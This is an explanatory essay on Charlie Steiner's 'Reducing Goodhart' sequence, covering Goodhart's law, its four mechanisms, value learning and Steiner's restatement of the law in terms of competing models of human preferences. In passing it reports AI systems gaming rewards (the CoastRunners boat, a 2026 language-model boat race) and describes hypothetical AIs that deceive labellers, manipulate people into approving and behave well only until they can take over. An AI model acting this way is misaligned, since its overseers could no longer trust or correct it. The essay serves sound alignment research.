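# Charlie Steiner's "Reducing Goodhart": Goodhart's law as a problem of modelling human preferences

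## Before 2021: Goodhart's law, its four mechanisms and the search for human values

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart* is a sequence of five posts about AI systems that learn human values. It began to appear in August 2021 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked sites where AI safety researchers discuss their work, and Steiner later rewrote it. He argues that people have no single set of true values for an AI to get wrong. Writers on AI usually state Goodhart's law as though such a set existed, so Steiner argues that the law must be restated in terms of disagreement between different reasonable models of what people want.

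Goodhart's law is the observation that optimizing a measure tends to break its link with what people wanted it to measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that any statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that later writers have stretched the phrase, perhaps to the point of ambiguity. Steiner illustrates the law with a school test. Suppose officials want students to get a general education, and scores on a short 100-question test match how much students know, but only as long as nobody teaches to the test. If the officials change the schools in whatever way raises scores, they will end up with teachers who drill those 100 questions and teach nothing else.

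### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In December 2017 Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, posted a "Goodhart Taxonomy" on LessWrong that distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Here V stands for the true goal and U for the proxy, the measurable quantity that someone optimizes instead. Garrabrant's running example is basketball, where height correlates with skill.

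The mildest mechanism, *regressional* Goodhart, requires only noise in the proxy. Let U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the true value and X is random error. Selecting for high U then selects partly for high V and partly for high X. If V and X are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, variance 1), U has variance 2 and its covariance with V is 1, so the expected value of V given U is U/2. An option that scores 4 has an expected V of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error. The proxy is unbiased in the ordinary sense, since options whose true value is 2 score 2 on average. The shortfall comes from choosing options by their score. Height, for example, is an imperfect proxy for basketball ability. The best player of the day was 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Garrabrant advises taking the highest-scoring option anyway,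 because it still has the highest expected V, and looking for proxies that track the goal more closely. Anyone who also needs an accurate estimate of V can discount the score or check it against a second proxy with independent errors.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this shouldn't count as Goodhart's law, because the measure was already imperfect before anyone selected on it and is no worse at the top of the range. In the example above, a score of 4 still beats a score of 3, by 2 to 1.5. Manheim and Garrabrant keep the category and call it the most fundamental of the four, since it affects every inexact metric. Both sides agree on the arithmetic, but the objection matters for what follows because a disappointing result is much less serious than a harmful one.

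The first mechanism to cause harm is *extremal* Goodhart, where selection goes beyond the range in which anyone observed the correlation. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball. Garrabrant also gives a geometric version, in which U and V are correlated normal variables but only points inside some large circle around the origin are possible. If we draw a few points and pick the one with the highest U, its V will tend to be high too. As we draw more points, the pick moves along the edge of the circle towards the point where U is largest, and V is zero there. The remedy is to choose a high U, but not one so high that it leads to situations unlike those in which U proved reliable. One method is quantilization, which means picking at random from the better-scoring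 options instead of taking the best.

In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy U is correlated with the goal V but does not cause it, so raising U may fail to raise V. For example, someone who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and take up the sport. Practice improves their skill (U) without increasing their height (V). According to Garrabrant, the telltale sign is that the problem disappears when one only picks among existing cases, since choosing skilled players from a crowd does turn up tall people. It is therefore better to select among existing cases where possible, and otherwise to work out the causal structure first and check that U causes V.

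*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with a different goal, W. If that agent knows that somebody is selecting on the proxy U, it has a reason to make high U coincide with high W, as when aspiring basketball professionals lie about their height. In Garrabrant's AI case, V is doing what humans want forever. U is doing what humans want during training, while the AI is too weak to take over. W is whatever the AI would do with the universe. Keeping the proxy secret may work against employees but is unlikely to work against a superintelligence. Garrabrant also suggested choosing a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that an adversary has no room to add anything. He immediately added that this was not a good plan, just the only one he had.

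Manheim and Garrabrant made the scheme more precise in their 2018 paper. In their setup, a regulator cannot act on the goal directly and so permits only those states of the world whose metric exceeds some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. They split the extremal mechanism in two. In "model insufficiency", someone fits too simple a curve because the higher-order terms were too small to notice, and selection moves to where those terms are large. In a "change in regime", the fit was right for the observed range but the world works differently beyond it, as the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. They divide causal failures by whether the regulator intervenes on a shared cause of goal and metric, on a link between them, or on the metric itself, like a teacher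 who alters the grades. They also distinguish adversarial cases where agents exploit a metric for ends they already had from "cobra effects", where the regulator's own incentive creates the problem. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed them.

### Learning what people want from what they do

Value learning is the problem of getting an AI to learn what people want and act on it. It appeals to researchers because nobody has managed to write down human values, and small errors in a written objective can have bad results. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, describes its most demanding form, in which the AI infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximizes it more capably than people could, whereas an AI that only imitated people would at best match them.

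The standard technique is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function and the system searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that most versions assume the person acts optimally, or optimally with some noise, so that better actions are only more probable. But human error is more systematic than noise, so if a person makes the same mistake every day, such an algorithm will infer that the person wants the result.

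The four mechanisms make the prospects for learning human values look bleak. Suppose an AI tries to learn people's values, V, and ends up with U. U will differ somewhat from V because the AI has finite data and a simplified model of the person. Each mechanism is then a way for a powerful optimizer of U to produce outcomes that are bad according to V. The plans it ranks highest will be the ones it most overrates. They will be far from any situation in which people gave it evidence. They may produce signs that people are satisfied without satisfying them, and anyone who can influence the AI's evidence has a reason to do so. Better data reduces the difference between U and V, but no learning method eliminates it, so none is safe if any difference at all leads to disaster.

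A reader's comment under Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* gives a numerical example of how leaving one variable out of a proxy can do damage. The true goal is V = x + 2y, but the proxy is U = x, because y has always been 10 and nobody has noticed that it matters. At the start x is 2 and V is 22. Optimization raises x to 10 and V to 30. But x and y draw on the same pool of resources, and their sum cannot exceed 20, so each further unit of x reduces y by one. When x reaches 20, y is 0 and V has fallen to 20, below its starting value of 22.

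Still, a gap between proxy and goal does not guarantee this. Armstrong distinguishes a weak form of the law, on which the proxy U and the goal V merely differ, from a strong form, on which maximizing U leaves things worse than some default policy would have. A nail factory run by a powerful AI that counts straight pieces of metal instead of nails is an example of the strong form. Suppose an AI knows U, and its uncertainty about the difference between V and U is symmetric. Errors in either direction then cancel in expectation, and the AI maximizes U blindly. If it is told that the strong form holds, the symmetry breaks, because it now knows that maximizing U scores worse on V than the default, which gives it grounds to do something else. This is a gain from very little information, though perhaps a slight one. A commenter replied that the restriction penalizes only one policy, and that without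 more knowledge of how U and V differ, the AI will find another policy with an equally extreme U.

### Doubts that there is a V

All of this assumes that human values, V, exist and that the hard part is reaching them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had already cast doubt on that in "The easy goal inference problem is still hard", an essay that Shah republished in the same series. Christiano argues that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, finding a reasonable approximation to what the person wants remains an open problem. A perfect model of behaviour only lets an AI imitate the person. To make better decisions than the person, the AI also needs a model of human mistakes to tell it which parts of the behaviour to discard, and more accurate prediction does not supply one. Christiano suspected that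 cognitive science was more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it.

Armstrong and Mindermann formalised the worry. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, such as one that ignores its reward and always produces that behaviour. Negating both the planner and the reward also leaves behaviour unchanged. If −p is the planner that does with any reward what p would do with the opposite reward, then −p acting on −R behaves exactly as p does acting on R. Somebody who always chooses tea over coffee may prefer tea and follow that preference, or prefer coffee and choose against it. More observation cannot separate the two accounts, because they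 predict the same choices.

Preferring the simpler explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They prove that the twins are about equally simple in any reasonable programming language, since turning one into the other takes only two minus signs. The simplest pairs are useless ones, such as a planner that picks whatever gives the most immediate reward, joined to a reward for doing exactly what the person does, which implies that nobody ever errs. They conjecture, with qualitative support, that a sensible account is more complex, because it must record details such as how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it sways them more over chocolate than over wine. An AI therefore needs "normative assumptions", beliefs about which rewards and which mistakes are likely,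 and it cannot get these from behaviour alone. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational, and Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair".

The theorem only limits what an observer can infer, so a person could still have a definite R that their behaviour doesn't reveal. The evidence that Armstrong and Mindermann collect on human judgements of rationality is harder to reconcile with a definite R. These judgements differ between cultures, between members of one culture, and within one person after a little argument. People's reports of their own values also change with the order of the questions. In the discussion under his essay, Shah still defended the idea of a true utility function, arguing that one could rank every possible sequence of actions, take the best, and find a utility function that makes it optimal. A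 commenter replied that "best" already contains the judgement in dispute. Shah agreed that the word was normative but held that there is, in principle, some best way of making such judgements.

*The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, which Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex in September 2018, approaches the question through the meaning of ordinary words. Scandinavian countries are the happiest if surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries if they ask about positive emotion, and African countries if they ask how meaningful life feels. These differences don't make happiness unreal, since everyone agrees that a healthy millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. But people learned the word from cases like those, where all the ingredients of happiness rise and fall together, so they can't use such cases to settle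 which ingredient the word refers to.

Alexander thinks morality works the same way, and compares it to the San Francisco Bay Area's rail map. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland it makes no difference which line you board, but further on, one line ends in Richmond and another in Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict moral rules all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, yet each group's ideal future appals the others. This resembles the extremal mechanism, except that there is no V. Several stand-ins agree in everyday life and disagree at the extremes, and no further quantity determines which one failed. Steiner would later build the restated law on this pattern. Alexander limits the point to people who, like him, take ethics to be about our own concept of morality. Someone who believes in moral facts independent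 of that concept can aim at those facts instead.

Steiner came to the problem through the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", the habit of predicting things by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. To predict a friend's lunch order, for example, people consider what the friend likes and what is on the menu. In "The Artificial Intentional Stance", a 2019 post, Steiner argued that a value-learning AI would need to copy this way of thinking, and that adding it as a special rule to an otherwise physical model of the world would fail. In the sentence "you want to eat a strawberry", "you" and "want" belong to the intentional stance, but so do "eat" and "strawberry", which people understand in terms of what they can do with things. The AI would therefore need a whole model of the world at that level, connected to its planning.

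Such a model is hard to train for the reason Christiano gave. An AI rewarded for accurate prediction will drift towards describing people in terms of physiology or physics, which leave out desires. Steiner doubted that rewarding efficient prediction would work either, because the psychological models people use have changed over history, so efficiency evidently does not pick out a single model. The AI would have to learn from people how they understand each other, in enough detail to be useful but not so much that beliefs and desires disappear. In 2019 Steiner had no practical way to teach it this.

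## August and September 2021: from True Values to competent preferences

Steiner published the first three posts in 2021: "Introduction to Reducing Goodhart" on 26 August, "Competent Preferences" on 2 September and "Goodhart Ethology" on 17 September. He had meant to write about AI designs that escape Goodhart's law, but as he wrote he became increasingly convinced that he was talking nonsense. The usual form of the law compares U with V, and under it every proposed value learner fails because the two are never exactly the same. Steiner concluded that the comparison itself was the problem because V does not exist.

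Steiner's argument starts from the fact that a person is a physical system, a collection of atoms that behaves like an agent only within a narrow band of temperatures and pressures. Nobody has an explicit utility function in their head, so an observer has to make choices to say what a person wants, such as which atoms count as part of the person and what to do when the person says different things at different times. In the version he first posted, Steiner said the answer depends on five things: the state of the environment, the physical system whose preferences are being inferred, the method of inference, the way of resolving inconsistencies, and the way of extending the result to new situations. He thinks no single set of choices is privileged, and that different choices can give very different values.

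Someone might say every morning that they want to stop smoking, yet buy cigarettes every evening. An observer who trusts considered statements will infer that the person wants to quit but has a weak will, while one who trusts purchases will infer that the person wants to smoke and habitually says respectable things. In Steiner's view, the observers could not determine who is right even from a complete description of the person's atoms, because each assumes a different theory of what counts as wanting something.

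This goes further than Armstrong's result, which left open whether a definite set of values lies behind people's behaviour. It is also harder to establish because, as readers soon pointed out, one method could be correct even though different methods give different answers. Steiner accepts that people have values in the everyday sense. He denies only that they have a single function over all possible worlds, any departure from which is a loss. He calls this supposed function "True Values" and the version of Goodhart's law that relies on it "Absolute Goodhart". He wanted to replace Absolute Goodhart with a "Relative Goodhart" that needs no such standard. The sequence's title is a pun, since "reducing Goodhart" means both making AI systems do fewer things people don't want and explaining the law reductively, by showing how it arises from facts about people and the models they make of each other.

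### What makes a preference competent

If there are no True Values, it is puzzling that Goodhart's law seems so obviously true. "Competent Preferences" approaches this puzzle through a story about dolphins whose trainers gave them a fish for each piece of trash they removed from the pool. The dolphins learned to hoard trash, rip it up and deliver it one scrap at a time.

Anyone who hears this story makes a small model of the situation without noticing. The model has three variables: how much trash is in the pool, whether the dolphins are delivering any, and whether they get a fish. In it, the trainers want a clean pool and the dolphins want fish. The trainers rewarded the dolphins for delivering trash, which used to go along with a clean pool but stopped doing so. Steiner argues that the evidence for Goodhart's law consists of many such stories, and that in each one the listener compares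 the outcome with values taken from a model. The comparison is easy when there is one obvious way to model the people involved, so we can see that the trainers didn't get what they wanted without knowing their complete utility function.

Steiner calls a preference "competent" if attributing it to a person is very useful for predicting what they do across many contexts, especially those they are likely to face. For example, someone competently prefers two bananas to one if an observer who assumes this keeps predicting their choices correctly. A preference is incompetent, even if the person states it sincerely, if their answer changes with the wording of the question or the order in which they read arguments for and against, similar people disagree, and the preference doesn't help to explain anything else they want.

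Competent preferences can be narrow in scope, whereas True Values would have to resemble a theory of everything. Steiner compares competent preferences to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. The law is a useful regularity within a certain range of conditions, but it is not fundamental and fails outside that range. The preference for two bananas likewise leaves most of a person's behaviour unexplained.

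Steiner suggests that one way to measure competence is to take the bits of predictive usefulness a model provides over some period and subtract the bits needed to describe the model. As an invented example, suppose the dolphin trainers make 100 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fish out a floating bag themselves, object to shredded paper in the water, or give a reward for a scrap. Someone with no model gives each outcome a probability of 1/2. An observer who assumes that the trainers want a clean pool predicts every decision with 90% confidence and is right 90 times. Each correct prediction gains log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, over guessing, and each wrong one loses log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 2.32 bits. The total gain is 90 × 0.85 − 10 × 2.32, or about 53 bits.

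The rival hypothesis is that the trainers want scraps of trash. It fits the payments but little else, so suppose the observer can predict with only 60% confidence and is right 60 times, for a gain of about 3 bits. If each hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the preference for a clean pool has a competence of 33 bits and the preference for scraps has a competence of −17 bits, so the observer does better to leave the preference for scraps out of the model. The clean-pool hypothesis also explains the payments if the trainers believed each delivery left the pool cleaner.

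Subtraction still cannot rule out the hypothesis that the trainers want a filthy pool and always act against their own wishes, because that hypothesis predicts the same 100 decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that such a reversal adds almost no complexity, so only a restriction on the kind of model allowed can exclude it. Steiner considers only agent-shaped models, which describe a person as something with beliefs, desires and available actions. He also wants these models to include human limitations. For example, he could physically make the movements that would cure cancer, but the fact that he doesn't make them doesn't mean he prefers cancer. He admits that the boundary of this set of models is still partly "magic", his word for a step that should be possible but that nobody knows how to carry out. For now he asks readers to use common sense, so the measure relies on some of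 the judgement it is supposed to explain.

Competence also doesn't measure importance, because it depends only on how useful a preference is to whoever is predicting the person's behavior. People may be fairly rational about trivial purchases and confused about something they hold dear. Steiner thinks competence and importance can differ only so far, because it is hard to regard a preference as very important if it is almost useless for predicting what its owner does.

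An AI cannot rule out every plan that violates one of people's competent preferences, because these preferences conflict. Steiner wants bacon and also wants to stay slim. Both preferences help predict what he does, and every possible future frustrates some preference. He therefore singles out "one-sided" competent preferences, which no comparably predictive preference opposes. The trainers' preference for a clean pool is one of these. Finding them requires a way to tell whether two preferences conflict when they belong to models that divide up the world differently. Steiner assumes such a method but does not supply one.

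A reader asked what it could mean to violate a competent preference. If the rule "prefers two bananas to one" is competent because it predicts well, a violation might just be a failed prediction. Steiner replied that he meant only that the person doesn't get what they prefer, as when somebody who wants two bananas receives one. He also considered a sharper objection, that the rule "prefers two bananas, except when the AI gives them one" might predict even better, and that with enough such exceptions no preference would ever be violated. But competence depends on how well a model explains a person's behaviour, not on how often the person gets their way. Someone who has received one banana at a time all their life can still competently prefer two, if that preference helps explain how they have reacted to getting one.

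### Misjudging what the AI will do

"Goodhart Ethology" examines how Goodhart's law shows up in particular machine learning methods, much as ethology studies how animals behave in the wild. Steiner planned to describe what people dislike in each case without mentioning True Values. This proved difficult because in many cases people are simply wrong about what will happen when they turn on the AI. Describing such an obvious mistake tends to sound like an appeal to objective values, whether or not any exist.

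Curve fitting means drawing a curve through data points and using it to estimate values elsewhere. A curve that passes exactly through every point usually gives bad estimates between and beyond them, and the standard fix is to penalize complicated curves. Suppose the curve represents how people would rate various actions, and an AI takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Steiner wrote that this will predictably go wrong again because of the "optimizer's curse", another name for Garrabrant's regressional mechanism.

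A commenter objected, much as Garrabrant had, that the highest-scoring action is still the best choice, at least if all the estimates are equally noisy. Steiner agreed, but replied that the noise is not equal in curve fitting, because plausible curves that agree near the data diverge far from it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true ratings have mean 0 and variance 1. A familiar plan scores 3 with an error variance of 0.25, and a strange plan scores 5 with an error variance of 4. The expected true rating is the score divided by one plus the error variance, which is 2.4 for the familiar plan and 1 for the strange one, so the correction reverses their order. An AI that tracks its uncertainty this way will therefore tend to stay near its training data. Steiner thinks Absolute Goodhart suits this toy case well because the true curve is given from the start. Real value learners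 start with a messy physical situation, and turning it into points on a curve already requires interpretation.

Misjudgement is easiest to see when programmers write the reward themselves. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for finishing it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress towards finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players. Language models still behave this way. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave models a small text-based boat race without stating its goal. GPT-5-mini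 stepped back and forth over one rewarded tile, although Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed its laps.

The idea of competent preferences handles the boat example well. The programmers' choice of reward is some evidence that they didn't want to win the race, but the best explanation of everything they did is that they wanted to win and made a mistake. Steiner observes that this works only because competent preferences can have exceptions. If a preference had to show in every action, the programmers would not count as wanting the boat to finish.

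The same method gave good results in Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The score is an imperfect proxy there too. Bricks at the back are worth more, so a high-scoring agent goes for them first even if people would rather finish the round quickly. But barring bugs in the code, an agent that can only move a paddle will never rearrange the whole universe to win, which nobody would want, however long it trains. A gap between U and V causes disaster only if the actions available to the AI also allow a perverse solution, and the actions available in the real world allow many.

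People can often recognize what they want even when they cannot write it down, so supervised learning looks like a promising way to teach an AI human values. People label actions or outcomes as good or bad, and the AI learns to predict the labels. One danger is that a search for the highest-scoring outcome will find an adversarial example, an input that the learned model scores very differently from how people would. Steiner's example is "Maximum Dog", the kind of grotesque image produced by altering a picture to make an image classifier as confident as possible that it contains a dog. A universe chosen this way would probably violate so many human preferences that their vagueness would hardly matter.

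One defence is quantilization over a range of ordinary plans. It avoids adversarial examples by staying among familiar options, as the Breakout agent does by necessity, and by not seeking out the highest score. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% makes any plan at most 100 times more likely than it was in the ordinary distribution. A catastrophic plan that had one chance in a million now has at most one in 10,000, and the same limit applies to an equally rare brilliant plan. Steiner therefore considers quantilizers safe from adversarial examples but too weak for problems that people find hard. They also become less mild with repetition, since the factor of 100 can grow to 100¹⁰ over ten such choices in a row.

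The AI could also deceive the people who supply the labels, and modelling the labels more accurately does not prevent this. If it puts a pretty picture over the camera, people will label the scene as good, and the AI will have predicted the label correctly. With a perfect model of the world, such a system learns that "good" means whatever gets people to press the "like" button, and it will get them to press it regardless of what they want.

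For Steiner, an AI that infers people's values from signs of approval must do more than predict those signs. It has to model a person as a fallible agent and look for the preferences that explain the most relative to their complexity. Such a model will predict button presses less accurately than a purely physical one, but it can represent a person pressing the button by mistake, which an AI that learns only to predict labels cannot do.

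### Objecting to how the AI models people

People cannot competently judge some outputs. Suppose an AI has learned to rate plans for events and, when asked for the best one, always proposes something so odd that people's reactions depend on how it is described. Steiner thinks this is unlikely to happen by chance. More probably, designers would have patched the system against producing adversarial examples or manipulating people, leaving only the odd plans. People have no competent preference against such a plan, but something still seems to have gone wrong.

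He suggests that people in this position judge the process that produced the plan. Steiner explains what makes a process trustworthy by appealing to meta-preferences, which are preferences about how an AI should interpret people and resolve their conflicting wishes. He is trying to avoid the explanation that a trustworthy process serves people's True Values. Checking whether a process satisfies their meta-preferences can be as hard as assessing a chess move suggested by Garry Kasparov, which a weaker player may be unable to do despite having a competent preference for winning.

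Similar complaints arise when an AI learns by predicting people's behaviour, without any labels. A modest version of this approach uses predictions of what a person would do to help rate the AI's actions. In more ambitious versions, the AI predicts what a large civilization would conclude about human values, or what a branching tree of people would conclude if each answered part of the question. Steiner's main example was OpenAI Codex, which in 2021 was a model trained to predict computer code. A programmer wrote a prompt, and Codex produced a continuation that the programmer could treat as a solution. Training reduced Codex's prediction errors only by adjusting its parameters, so it had no opportunity to reduce them by hacking the computer it ran on.

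Steiner thought it too simple to say that Codex escaped Goodhart's law because it was not an agent. Codex modelled the world of code in great detail and chose highly optimized outputs, and in that sense it had learned human values for code. But it had learned them mixed up with human biases, heuristics and habits, and nobody could separate them. These remarks describe an earlier kind of system. As Çağatan and Zhao note, frontier model training now typically includes reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, which brings back a reward that a model can exploit.

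Prediction also has the limit that Shah and Christiano had described for imitation, which is that human answers may not be good enough for the hardest problems. Asking a model to predict something much cleverer than a person takes it outside its training data, where it is more likely to produce nonsense or flattery. In the best outcome Steiner could describe, designers would assemble many fast predictors of roughly human ability, avoid optimizing hard over their answers, and give them a single modest task, perhaps helping to design a better value learner.

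That better learner would presumably rely on an explicit model of people, as inverse reinforcement learning does. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows, and the robot learns it from the person's actions. The robot again models the person as an optimizer with some noise, who is exponentially less likely to make worse mistakes. If the probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of its utility, an action 3 units worse than the best is about 20 times less likely. Steiner doubts that this matches how people think of their own mistakes. He also expects failures like those of supervised learning, because many goals could explain the same action, and the robot may settle on a strange one and maximize it.

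Even if a hand-written utility function seemed to model people correctly, Steiner would expect its author to have misjudged its effects. An AI that learns from people can correct some errors of this kind. For example, a coffee-fetching robot about to run over a baby will see people rush for the stop button, and can take this as evidence that it is doing a bad job. But the robot interprets that evidence using its model of people, and its designers have no uniquely correct model to give it. People's opinions about how an AI should model them are as vague, changeable and contradictory as their other preferences. If such an AI decided that everyone should (or should not) have their mind uploaded to a computer, people might have to base their reaction mainly on whether they trusted its moral authority.

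One-sided competent preferences therefore cannot fully replace True Values. Steiner admits in the final post, "Goodhart: Endgame", that they do not easily capture what people find wrong with supervised learning. At the end of "Goodhart Ethology", he concludes that Absolute Goodhart works well for most of the cases he examined, especially those where people misjudge what an AI will do. In these cases people know well enough what they wanted, and talking as if they had True Values does little harm. But Absolute Goodhart does little to explain the complaint that an AI models people in a way they object to, because it compares a proxy with values that are supposed to exist before anyone models them.

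## Autumn 2021: Relative Goodhart and what it asks of an AI

Steiner took up this complaint in "Models Modeling Models", dated 2 November 2021 on the *Goodhart's Law* page of GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. He finished the sequence with "Goodhart: Endgame", listed under 19 November in the site's archive (GreaterWrong, 2021).

When Steiner says that he likes dancing, he is comparing it with other large parts of his day, such as taking the bus or playing computer games. When he says that he likes tasting sugar, he is comparing it with other brief sensations, such as touching sandpaper or stretching his back. The two remarks rely on different models of him. Both models are useful, but they can lead to different choices. An AI that used only the model of sensations might keep him at home eating sugar instead of letting him go dancing, which he doesn't want.

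Someone with a utility function would have no such conflicts, because a single function would rank every combination of dancing and sugar. Steiner thinks conflicts are almost unavoidable for a physical creature that relies on simple rules. People can picture a whole tic-tac-toe board and know what they want from it, but they can't do this for a whole galaxy. They instead apply their preferences to the parts and simple properties they understand, and these preferences may clash in ways they don't in tic-tac-toe.

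A more detailed model that covers both dancing and sugar could settle this case, but Steiner doesn't want an AI to model him in the greatest possible detail. In a model that detailed, whatever he did would count as what he wanted, or his wants would amount to obeying the laws of physics. An AI therefore has to decide how to model him before it can compare plans.

Some ways of settling conflicts are bad even when every individual decision looks acceptable. Suppose an AI resolves each apparent tie between people's moral intuitions by choosing whichever option leads to more paperclips. People object to this rule, but it is hard to object to any one choice, since their intuitions were evenly balanced. Looking for one-sided competent preferences doesn't reveal the problem either, because a tie has a preference on each side.

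### Preferences about interpretation

Someone who objects to a tie-breaking rule is expressing a meta-preference. People also have meta-preferences about which of their own desires to endorse. An AI has to infer meta-preferences from words and actions, as it does other preferences, and they are just as limited in scope and just as likely to conflict.

How easily an AI can learn meta-preferences depends on its design. A language model can readily state one, such as "it is bad to say that robbing a bank is good." But Steiner saw no satisfactory way for it to change how it models a person in response to that person's description of how they want to be modelled. An AI that plans using an explicit model of the world, including itself, could act on such a request more easily, though he found it harder to explain how that AI would reliably learn any human preferences at all.

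The result also depends on which evidence the AI trusts at the start. Suppose the smoker whose morning statements and evening purchases disagree adds, "Judge me by what I say in the morning." An AI that starts by trusting considered statements will accept this and keep trusting them, while one that starts by trusting purchases will treat the request as another thing said to sound respectable and keep trusting purchases. Both have consulted the smoker's meta-preferences as they understand them, and further conversation may never lead them to agree.

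Steiner replies that some dependence on the starting point is unavoidable. For example, someone has to decide before any learning begins that the AI should learn the values of humans and not of the evolutionary process that produced them. In "Goodhart: Endgame" he admits that using meta-preferences to judge how an AI infers preferences is self-referential, but says he finds this acceptable. That may be reasonable if the AI has a sensible starting point, but the smoker's case shows that meta-preferences alone can't determine which starting points are sensible.

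Steiner also uses meta-preferences to explain why value learning seems to require hitting a tiny target. If an AI models people in an alien way, some setting of its parameters might produce outcomes they like, but any small change seems likely to end in disaster. He suggests that much of this worry comes from expecting the AI to violate people's meta-preferences, and that writers have mistaken the worry for evidence that True Values are a single point.

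### Ten models of one diner

An especially important meta-preference for Steiner is that an AI should keep the world within the domain of validity of people's preferences. Each model could come with its own warning, as Newton's mechanics might come with a note that it is invalid above a tenth of the speed of light. Steiner finds this clumsy for abstract argument, so he prefers to consider many models together and define the domain as the situations in which they roughly agree about people's preferences. If two models attribute opposite wishes to someone in an unusual situation, that situation is outside the domain, even if the models always predict the same behaviour.

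Steiner uses a meal to show why an AI might choose an option on which its models of human preferences disagree. Suppose ten models predict how much someone will like a strange dish. Nine predict a rating of 2 out of 10, and the tenth predicts 1,000 out of 10. All ten predict a rating of 8 for a familiar dinner. The strange dish has a mean rating of (9 × 2 + 1,000)/10 = 101.8, so an AI that uses the mean will serve it. Its median and minimum ratings are both 2, so an AI that uses either will serve the familiar dinner.

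Steiner suggests giving more weight to pessimistic models or penalizing disagreement. The ten ratings of the strange dish have a standard deviation of about 299, and subtracting a third of that from the mean lowers the dish's score to 2. The median isn't really pessimistic, since it would approve a dish that six models rate 9 and four rate as poisonous. The minimum would reject that dish, but it lets one low rating rule out any dish, and with thousands of models almost every dish will get one. All these methods also assume that the models share a scale. If 10 really were the maximum, the strange dish would have a mean of only 2.8 and averaging would do no harm.

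According to Steiner, such caution makes no sense if one of the ten models is true and nobody knows which. The AI should then assign each model a probability, update on the evidence and maximize the expected rating. If the models are equally probable, the strange dish has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 1,000, and the AI should take the gamble.

But someone who believes in a true rating could also be cautious by treating the ten ratings as noisy measurements of it. Nine ratings of 2 would then be strong evidence that the 1,000 was a mistake, for the same reason that a high but very uncertain score shrinks in curve fitting. So the example doesn't show that there is no true model.

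The two views differ more clearly when the models predict exactly the same behaviour. On the standard approach, a believer in True Values can then never learn from behaviour which model is right, and must divide probability between them and maximize the average. Steiner can refuse to average because he thinks there is no hidden fact about which model is right. This removes the argument for averaging but doesn't justify caution. His caution comes from his own meta-preference against outcomes that make one model "super-duper-happy" while other reasonable models are merely "confused". An AI serving someone who enjoyed such gambles might reasonably order the strange dish.

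One reader proposed a practical version, in which programmers train several value functions from different random starting points and treat a situation as safe when the functions agree about it. This would be easy to build, but functions trained by the same method might agree in situations where a different method of inferring preferences would give a different answer.

### The law restated

To get Relative Goodhart, Steiner replaces "proxy" with "one model" and "True Values" with "other models", especially the models that come naturally to people when they reason in words. Applied to Garrabrant's four mechanisms, the substitution gives these results, in wording that is not Steiner's own:

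| Mechanism | Compared with True Values | Compared with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest-scoring option also selects for error in the proxy. | Choosing the option that one model rates highest also selects for whatever makes that model's rating higher than the others'. |
| Extremal | Extreme scores occur in situations where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. | Extreme ratings on one model occur in situations where models that used to agree no longer do. |
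| Causal | An action raises the proxy without affecting the goal. | An action raises one model's rating without affecting the others'. |
| Adversarial | Another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. | Another agent exploits one model for its own ends, and the outcome is bad according to the others. |

The regressional Goodhart calculation is the same when two models' ratings replace the proxy and the true value. Let one model's rating be A = C + X and another's be B = C + Y, where C is the part they share and C, X and Y are independent standard normal variables. A has variance 2 and its covariance with B is 1, so the expected value of B given A is A/2. An option that scores 4 on A therefore has an expected score of 2 on B, just as an option with a proxy score of 4 had an expected true value of 2.

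But the relation now works in both directions. In the original version, an option with a true value of 2 had an expected proxy score of 2, and this asymmetry identified the noisy variable. Here, an option that scores 4 on B has an expected score of only 2 on A, so the mathematics gives no reason to call either model the proxy. Steiner treats C only as what this pair of models has in common, not as the true value, and another pair would have a different C.

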